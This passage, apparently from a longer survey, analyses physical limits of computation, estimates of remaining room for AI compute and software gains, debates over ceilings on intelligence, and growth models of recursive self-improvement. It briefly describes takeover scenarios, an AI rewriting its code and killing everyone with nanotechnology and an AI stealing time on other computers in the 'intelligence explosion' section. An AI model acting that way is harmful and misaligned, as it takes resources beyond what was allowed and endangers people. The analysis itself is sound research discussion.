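In principle, then, there is no minimum amount of heat per operation. In practice, a reversible computer would still give off some, because it has to correct errors, and removing each error releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. It also needs extra steps and extra memory. Reversible circuits save the most energy when they move charge slowly, so a fast machine would need more of them. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd mentions that engineers had already built reversible circuits that gave off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues left such circuits out because they would require substantially redesigning the hardware. Reversible computing makes the Landauer figure a poor choice for an absolute ceiling, but it is no reason to expect chips to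 pass it soon.

### Speed, memory and the one-kilogram computer

Even a computer that gave off no heat would have a maximum speed, set by its energy. To compute, a machine has to move between distinguishable states. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a quantum system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, takes at least πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A machine can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. Unlike the energy in Landauer's limit, this energy does not have to turn into heat, so the machine can reuse it for the next operation.

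Some very simple systems reach this speed, such as Lloyd's example of quantum computers that store each bit in the magnetism of an atomic nucleus and flip it as fast as the energy of the interaction permits. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that the conditions for reaching the limit exactly are strict, and that a system so noisy that it has some chance of being in any of its possible states always falls short.

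Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, based on mass. Since a mass m contains energy mc², he argued that it could process at most mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. For a kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Later physicists objected that his derivation misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Applying Margolus and Levitin's formula to the same energy gives exactly four times his number.

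Lloyd applied that formula to what he called the "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more parts would not change the total rate, because each part would run more slowly. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each FLOP takes many elementary operations, but even allowing for that, the ultimate laptop would be more than 30 orders of magnitude faster.

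Lloyd estimated how much such a computer could remember by counting the states that its matter could be in. A system with N possible states can store log₂ N bits, which gave him about 2 × 10³¹ bits for the ultimate laptop. Jacob Bekenstein had found a more general limit by considering what happens when an object falls into a black hole. If the object held too much information for its size and energy, its fall would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate. Lloyd points out in *Computational capacity of the universe* that only black holes reach Bekenstein's limit. A one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and it would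 evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

Nobody could build the ultimate laptop with any known technology. Its memory would be a plasma at several hundred million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each of those operations erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would use, and give off as heat, more than a hundred times the power that the Earth receives from sunlight.

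The limits on speed and memory are too remote to matter for AI, because any machine that resembles a current one would run out of power or overheat long before it came near them. *superintelligent ai is possible in the 2020s* cites a theoretical limit of about 10⁴⁸ FLOP/s per kilogram as a sign that AI has plenty of room to improve. The conclusion may be right, but that number does little to support it, since other limits would stop progress much earlier.

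The speed of light, by contrast, already affects chip design. An H100 goes through 1.83 billion cycles per second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. Parts of a computer further apart than that cannot exchange a signal within a cycle, so a bigger machine can do more work at once but can't necessarily finish a chain of dependent steps sooner.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left

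Forethought combines hardware limits with a guess about software, and expresses both in effective compute. It leaves aside regulation, diminishing returns and anything else that might stop progress earlier.

Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within present technology, based on the 200-fold estimate, and by about six in total if they approach the Landauer limit. It bases its estimate of how far the number of chips could grow on electricity. AI chips used an estimated 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and it supposes that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by about 3,000 times. Together, the two gains multiply to 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add about nine more. The total is not very sensitive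 to these numbers. If AI's starting share of electricity were three times higher, for example, the total would fall by only half an order of magnitude.

Forethought estimates that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. Adding improvements in chip technology brings the total to 18, adding production on Earth brings it to 23, and adding all the Sun's energy brings it to 32. Software contributes more than chip technology or production on Earth, and it is the only part that an AI could gain by rewriting code on a machine it already has.

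It is also the least certain part. The estimate begins with the computation a person's brain does while growing up and learning. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. Forethought compares this with the training of a future model it calls GPT-6. No model of that name existed at the time, so Forethought guessed the training budget by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The result was 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times what a person needs. Forethought therefore concludes that software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a human.

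The comparison works only if 10²⁹ FLOP of training produces roughly the ability that a person gets from 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap in efficiency would be smaller than five orders of magnitude if the model turned out much more capable than any person, and larger if it turned out less capable.

Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, a range it takes from Davidson and Houlden. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and an AI could learn from much better material. The brain also has to work within the constraints of biology, and evolution found its design by blind search. These are good reasons to think that human learning is not the best possible, but they don't show how much better learning could be. The range came largely from asking people how big each gain might be. At the top end, their separate guesses add up to 14 orders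 of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduced this to 10, partly because they might have counted some of the gains twice.

The table shows how the software estimate changes if one or more of these assumptions fail. All figures are orders of magnitude.

| Changed assumption | Gap to human learning | Room beyond human learning | Total for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4–10 | 9–15 |
| The brain performs 10¹² FLOP/s | 8 | 4–10 | 12–18 |
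| The brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2 | 4–10 | 6–12 |
| A model matches a person after 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 | 4–10 | 7–13 |
| Nothing can learn more efficiently than a person | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and nothing can learn more efficiently | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total thus runs from 2 to 18 orders of magnitude under assumptions that are hard to rule out. Past gains narrow this range only slightly. The largest long-run estimate for language models is a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a little over four orders of magnitude, and much of it depended on growing compute budgets. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would be far beyond any yet measured. However, past gains mostly show how much less compute was needed to reach a given level of performance, and researchers stopped well short of any known limit.

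Even the lowest row of the table leaves room for a 100-fold gain in effective compute without new hardware. How much more capable that would make an AI is a separate question.

### Whether the brain is already near the limit

People disagree about how close the human brain is to the physical limits of computation, and so about how much room there is for improvement. Yudkowsky claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. His reason was that a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane after each signal. He took this as one sign that AI could become much more efficient than a brain. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, replied that the brain is close to the limits for conventional, non-reversible computers. He concluded that an AI on ordinary chips could not suddenly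 become many orders of magnitude more efficient than a person.

How far the brain is from the physical limit on efficiency depends on which limit is used. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Forethought's Landauer figure is 600,000 times higher, which is close to Yudkowsky's number, but it leaves out most of the energy needed for reliability and wiring. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling for CMOS includes both, and is about 90 times higher than the brain's rate if the brain's operations have roughly 4-bit precision. On these numbers, the brain is much closer to the limit than Yudkowsky claimed, though it has not reached it.

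These comparisons are only as reliable as the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. *superintelligent ai is possible in the 2020s* gives a range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. The low end would make the brain about 200 times less efficient than the chips of early 2025, while the high end would put its efficiency more than ten million times above Forethought's Landauer figure. The highest estimates therefore make more sense as the computation needed to simulate a brain in fine detail than as a count of the operations it performs.

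Critics of Cannell also question whether energy efficiency matters so much. Aeroplanes may well use more energy than birds to carry a kilogram over a kilometre, but they are far more useful in war and trade. An AI also doesn't have to run on 20 watts, as a brain does. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains, and at 10¹³ FLOP per joule it could perform a human lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes. Cannell accepts that AI will outperform people, and thinks an AI with roughly human ability might run 100 or 1,000 times faster than a person. He objects to a narrower scenario, in which an AI only slightly more intelligent than people rewrites its code on ordinary chips, becomes vastly more efficient within days, and then kills everyone with nanotechnology. Critics answer that an AI could also gain by designing better hardware or obtaining more of it. Cannell replies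 that this takes time and resources.

The more basic problem is that we can infer very little about software from the energy efficiency of hardware. The energy a task takes is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation. Physics limits the energy per operation, but the number of operations depends on the method. A chip at the Landauer limit could still waste nearly all its operations. Finding the shortest round trip through 25 cities by checking every route takes about 13 orders of magnitude more steps than using Held and Karp's method. Similarly, a brain could use almost the least possible energy for each signal and still use far more signals than it needs to learn something.

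Cannell has a separate argument about software, which he describes as softer and less quantitative. He thinks the brain's learning methods are also efficient, and cites his record of predicting that AI would improve mainly through more compute. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he adds that human programmers such as John Carmack, known for his fast graphics code, soon reached the best software each new generation of hardware could support. But reaching the limit in graphics does not show that anyone has reached it in machine learning. AlphaEvolve sped up a routine in Gemini's training code by 23%, which shows that even expert, heavily used code can still be improved.

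If Cannell is right that the brain learns about as efficiently as anything can, the extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate disappear, but the gap between current AI and the brain remains. *superintelligent ai is possible in the 2020s* points out that if people get more intelligence from each unit of compute than AI systems do, better algorithms must exist, and an efficient brain would be an example of one.

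That example may overstate how easily AI could catch up. A newborn brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't include that search. An AI might need a great deal of compute to find something as good, but it could then copy the design into every successor without repeating the search.

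## From a limit on computation to a limit on ability

Even if we knew exactly how much effective compute an AI could reach, we wouldn't know how capable it would be, because how much extra compute helps depends on the task and the method. A processor a thousand times faster lets a chess program play better moves, but it doesn't improve a pocket calculator, which already gives the right answer at once.

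### Thinking faster and thinking better

A dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast its brain ran. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this example among the computer scientist Toby Walsh's arguments against a runaway rise in machine intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter makes the same distinction more formally in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), separating a "speed explosion", a rapid rise in computing resources, from a rapid rise in intelligence itself.

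Hutter considers an agent that observes its surroundings and acts on them. If both speed up equally, the agent behaves the same as before, only faster as measured by an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations, so it should make better decisions. But it also gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

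Speed and quality are hard to separate when there is a deadline. A chess program that examines a thousand times as many positions in three minutes will choose better moves, even though its method is the same. Other methods stop improving after a while, however long they run, and Hutter thinks this is common in complicated learning problems. Chalmers agrees that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence.

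Speed alone could still matter a great deal. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Hundreds of simulated researchers could do that much thinking in a second if each ran about 160 million times faster than a person. At Cannell's factor of 1,000, they would need just under two days. But the Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and separate uranium, and faster thinking would not have sped up that work by nearly as much.

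Hutter doubts that an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. His judgement supports the objection from finite hardware, but he gives no calculation to support it. He would be wrong if the first self-improving systems used their hardware very inefficiently, as Forethought's estimates suggest they might.

### Six ceilings

People often assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only when it reached the limits of intelligence itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that it could stop much earlier, and lists six kinds of ceiling:

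- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that started from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Intelligence per unit of resource: even with the best algorithms and hardware, our solar system has only one star to supply energy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The hardware paradigm: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
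- The algorithmic paradigm: the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best program that could run on the same compute.
- Training data: the available data contain little about some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words.
- The starting system: the first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop the climb early, as EURISKO did.

At any given time, the lowest of these ceilings limits an AI's ability. An AI that only rewrites its code cannot raise the hardware ceiling, but it could get past the algorithmic one by inventing a new kind of program. Two self-improving systems with the same hardware could therefore end up at very different levels of ability.

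Ord's point about data also means that unlimited compute would not necessarily produce an AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Ord thinks performance might level off on tasks where no such check exists, even if effective compute went to infinity.

Chalmers treats this as a question of correlation. Suppose programming skill can amplify itself, but we care about another ability, such as scientific judgement. His argument requires only that enough programming skill would bring any given level of scientific judgement, even if the two don't rise in step. This works if programming skill can rise without limit. If it has a ceiling, a weak correlation might leave scientific judgement little better than before.

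### Games and the weather

Noughts and crosses has a lower limit on ability than any other familiar game. A careful player never loses, and as Hutter says, nothing could play more intelligently than that. A bright ten-year-old can play this well, and so would draw every game against a superintelligence.

Checkers is much harder, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but researchers proved in 2007 that it too ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The best human players had already come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, who dominated the game from the 1950s to the early 1990s, lost fewer than ten serious games in about forty years.

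Chess also has a perfect strategy in theory, which is to search every line of play to the end. No existing computer comes close to doing this. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

In both chess and Go, the best human players were far below the highest level possible. The highest human chess rating is 2,882, while the best programs are rated around 3,600, though the gap is approximate because people and programs mostly play in separate competitions. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in 2017, after three days of learning by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Before such programs existed, nobody could have told from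 human play alone how much better play could get.

Weather forecasting has a different kind of limit. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow. If errors of every size doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by about a week, and there would be no fixed limit. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each further improvement in detail then extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total extension approaches a limit, usually estimated at about two weeks for day-to-day weather. An AI with unlimited compute could not forecast rain on a particular day three months ahead.

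A limit on prediction is not quite a limit on ability, though. Someone who can't predict a flood can still build a flood wall. An AI might likewise handle an unpredictable system by making plans that work whatever the system does.

### Chalmers on upper limits and diminishing returns

Chalmers considers whether human intelligence might already be at or near the highest possible level. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution, which has no foresight, had reached the limit just recently. He also takes up a point from one of his critics, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible. This is a good argument against an exact coincidence, but it doesn't show whether the limit is slightly or far above human intelligence.

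Another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers could never build machines in a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replies that superintelligence doesn't require a higher class. If people belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do mice, apes and Einstein, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the limit of what that class allows.

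Better designs might also exist but be out of reach, because human intelligence could be a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop progress, because there are so many ways to vary a design. A designer can also go straight to a promising design that is quite different from the current one, which evolution cannot do.

He considers diminishing returns a more serious obstacle, since they could stop the process well below any true limit. His main reply is that small differences in design ability often lead to large differences in results. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

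The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It gives no evidence about whether returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Turing's talent was for design, and that some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design computers.

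Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns is better than Chalmers's evidence against them. Thorstad cites a study of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The study found that research productivity in the field fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the doubling continued only because companies kept putting in more people and money. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Chalmers also argues that even if gains in intelligence are limited, a large gain in speed on top of them would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

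### Does ability grow more slowly than compute?

Thorstad also argues that ability does not grow exponentially even where compute does. He relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, compute use grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He says anyone who disagrees should name a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially.

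The trouble with this argument is that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ord explains that each rating reflects a more basic number, the player's strength, and that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength. The table shows an imaginary program that gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves, ignoring draws.

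| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's Elo rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its success rate seems to be levelling off.

A bounded measure of ability can become infinite when it is converted to another scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. Its intelligence becomes infinite at perfect play if it is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead. He thinks the original scale is more natural, since the program improves only a little in the final step. Ord makes the same point about the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time goes to infinity if the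 system becomes perfectly reliable, even though perfect reliability at a simple job is not extraordinary.

The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is somewhat like this. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. Ord notes that it has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, so it is one answer to Thorstad's request for a measure. But an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests. The AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

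Thorstad's claim is about how ability grows compared with compute, and changing the scale used to measure ability doesn't always overturn it. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 Elo points, the odds of winning rise 3.2-fold each time, which is growth as the square root of compute. Ability then grows more slowly than compute whether it is measured by Elo rating or by odds. If each tenfold increase added over 400 points, the odds would grow faster than compute, even though the rating still rose by a fixed amount each time.

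Slow growth can still add up to a lot. If every tenfold gain added 200 points, Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude from software would mean 2,400 points, about the distance from a casual club player to the best programs. The lowest estimate of possible software gains, two orders of magnitude, would add 400 points, roughly the gap between an international master and the world champion. Real returns would probably fall as play approached perfection, and other abilities may not behave like chess. But even if Thorstad is right that ability lags far behind compute, the gains could be large enough to matter.

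### Limited gains at several levels

Turchin and Denkenberger's argument for a mild superintelligence does not depend on unlimited gains from any one source, because gains at different levels of self-improvement multiply. If hardware, learning and code each gave a fivefold gain and then stopped, the total gain would be 125-fold. On a fixed machine, where hardware cannot contribute, it would be 25-fold.

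This is a good reason not to infer a low limit on the whole from a low limit on one part. But the gains multiply fully only if they are independent, and they often overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A large combined gain in effective compute can also add only modest ability. At 200 Elo points per factor of ten, a 125-fold gain adds about 420 points. Several limited gains could take an AI from human level to somewhat beyond the best humans, but the argument alone doesn't establish much more than that.

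### The environment as a bottleneck

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion overestimates the importance of the brain. He published an essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary: "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". On this view, most human intelligence is in our civilisation, including books, tools, institutions and other people, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much more.

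Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argues that human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He points out that the theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds with no patterns, while our world has many. He illustrates this with ways of predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession bases its prediction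 on earlier flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. It works for a coin with any bias. But if the coin strictly alternates, the rule's prediction stays close to 50%, while a person soon notices the pattern.

A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, and there could be predictors more general than a person. None of them does well in a world of pure chance, but that is a very small disadvantage in ours, so Yudkowsky's reply refutes the argument from the theorem. He adds that natural selection never optimised humans for the Moon, yet they can walk on it and an octopus can't, because human intelligence solves a much more general problem.

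Yudkowsky's answer on the environment is less conclusive. Human Go masters depend on a long tradition and on strong opponents, much as Chollet says all intelligence does. AlphaGo Zero had neither and surpassed them in three days. Yudkowsky asks why general problem-solving should be any different, given that human civilisation also taught itself. One reason is that a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero's environment ran as fast as its hardware allowed. Nobody can simulate a living cell or an economy that well, so an AI learning about them would have to wait for the results of real experiments.

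Chollet is right that many abilities depend on information that can't be obtained by thinking alone. But this limits the speed at which an AI can learn more than the amount it can eventually know. An AI could also read far more of what civilisation has written than any person could, and it might draw conclusions from existing data that people have missed.

### How close people are to the ceiling

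The clearest evidence that people are near the ceiling at a task would be a proof of what perfect performance is and a record of people coming close to it. Both exist for checkers and for noughts and crosses. Without a proof, the next best evidence would be that much more compute and much better methods had failed to beat the best people. Humans seemed to have nearly mastered chess and Go until computers beat the best players.

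Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed a general measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the measure has a maximum that no real computer can reach. Hutter sees no good argument that people would score close to that maximum. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people more intelligent than dogs, and the difference isn't just speed. But he can't rule it out, because behaviour that seemed irrational has often made sense once people understood the goal behind it, so we may be better at achieving our goals than we look. He also warns that a small difference in score might decide who wins a contest, as fractions of a second do in sport.

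Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* discusses whether thermodynamics limits any intelligence built from neurons, which the scientists interviewed generally considered an open question worth pursuing. If it does, people could be close to the limit for brains, but that limit wouldn't apply to machines, which aren't built from neurons. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evolution, noting that no animal has wheels or steel bones, but engineers build cars and skyscrapers.

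The answer may differ from one ability to another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence, because an AI can be outstanding overall and still fail at tasks that seem obvious to us. People might be close to the ceiling in some fields and far below it in others. Nobody can calculate perfect performance in scientific research or military planning, so the main evidence for a low ceiling there would be that AI systems with far more compute and better methods kept failing to outperform the best people.

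## How growth can be fast without being unbounded

A ceiling on ability limits how far an AI can improve, but not how quickly it gets there. Growth that eventually stops can reach a dangerous level sooner than growth that goes on forever. A few simple equations show when that happens and how long a ceiling delays the danger.

### The growth equation

Many models of recursive self-improvement begin with the equation

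dA/dt = k × Aʳ

where A is a measure of the AI's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback. When ability rises by 1%, dA/dt rises by about r%, so r plays the same role as the percentage in Cunningham and colleagues' test for whether growth would accelerate by itself.

When r is 1, ability grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. For other values, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, that is about 1.4 times as long, so the doublings get slower but never stop. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long. Growth is then singular, meaning that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. An AI that starts at level 1 would reach infinite ability at time 1/(k(r − 1)).

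The table compares five values of r. In each case, the AI starts at level 1, and k is the value at which exponential growth would double the AI's level every four months.

| r | Kind of growth | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 48 years | 4,800 years | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 8.7 years | 95 years | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | Never |
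| 1.5 | Singular | 10.4 months | 11.4 months | 11.5 months |
| 2 | Singular | 5.71 months | 5.77 months | 5.77 months |

When r is 1.5, ability passes level 10,000 only four days before the model's final date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite, and researchers who use such models generally expect them to break down before that date. But a model that fails in its last four days could still be accurate for the eleven months before.

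Growth can accelerate even if improvements keep getting harder to find. *Why AI may not foom*, an early essay from the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that makes the most cost-effective improvements first. The essay groups these improvements into batches that each double the quality of the AI's software. If each batch takes twice as much work as the last, and the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, every batch takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. Growth is slower than exponential only if the work more than doubles from one batch to the next, and it is faster than exponential if the work less than doubles.

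### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a standard model of how research produces new ideas, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than an exponential, since 1 − β is less than 1.

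That changes if AI systems do the research. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software and C the compute available to run it. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same machines. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, and the percentage growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling of efficiency. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling.

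The model assumes that research needs only labour, so it does not address whether a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research. It also assumes that researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Thorstad considers the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis undersupported, and λ and β are hard to measure precisely. When they are nearly equal, a small error can change the prediction from fading growth to singular growth. That uncertainty matters less for danger than for predictions about the distant future, which would be completely different. At the pace in the table, an AI would reach level 100 in 2.8 years with r at 0.9 and in 1.8 years with r at 1.1, a difference of only a year.

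### Solomonoff's series

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of singular growth in 1985, which Ord retells. Computing speeds were doubling every two years or so. If AI systems took over the research that kept this going, each doubling of speed would also double the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling would take half as long. The times would be 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 4 years:

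2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

This is the growth equation with r at 2. It assumes that twice as much labour does twice as much research, that ideas never get harder to find, and that a new generation of chips requires only thought. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, but nobody could design a new chip, build a factory for it and install the results in two minutes. The series must fail at some point, but its early terms are less implausible. The first five doublings would take just under 3.9 years instead of the usual ten, and the shortest would take about six weeks.

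### Felten's doubts

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued against a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For machine intelligence to become infinite at a fixed date, its doubling time would have to shrink to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially over time.

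Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the growth rate of human output has risen over the long run. Population once grew by about 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%. The economist Michael Kremer had found that over the last million years, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population size, which corresponds to r = 2. Christiano agreed with Felten that such growth can't continue indefinitely, but he thought it was more useful to ask whether there is still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year.

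Human population is a good example of fast growth that did not accelerate forever. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, when there were about three billion people, and has since fallen by more than half. Population growth had already transformed the planet before it began to slow.

In a second Princeton CITP post, Felten argued that even exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but takes about 70 years to double. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold in fifty years, yet in his view this had not fundamentally changed human existence. He also suggested that designing better machines might be like chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only a steady rise in Elo ratings. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth over time T is roughly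 proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

The chess comparison depends on the scale, as Ord's point about Elo ratings shows, and Felten admitted that nobody can be sure machine design works that way. But even on his assumption, the AI in the table would still reach level 100. If its rate of growth started at the same value and rose in proportion to log(1 + A), this would take just under ten years instead of 2.2, which would give people far more time to respond.

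### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses a nuclear reactor to introduce the possible outcomes of AI self-improvement. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If it is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. For self-improving AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

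In what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", this number is well below 1. If an AI has to multiply its total work by ten for each additional unit of gain, 1,000 units of work might produce a gain of 3 units. Putting those 3 units back into research would raise the total gain only to about 3.001, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

An "intelligence combustion" has a factor slightly above 1, like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. As AI systems take over more of the work, growth gradually speeds up. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that the economy might eventually double in between a month and a year. The disruption would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react.

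In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is far above 1 and the returns come quickly. The AI improves its own software, or buys or steals time on other computers, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to develop much more advanced technology.

The reactor also shows how much the speed of growth depends on the time between rounds. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, when the products of earlier fissions decayed. If the prompt neutrons, which come out at once, had been enough by themselves to give the same factor, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

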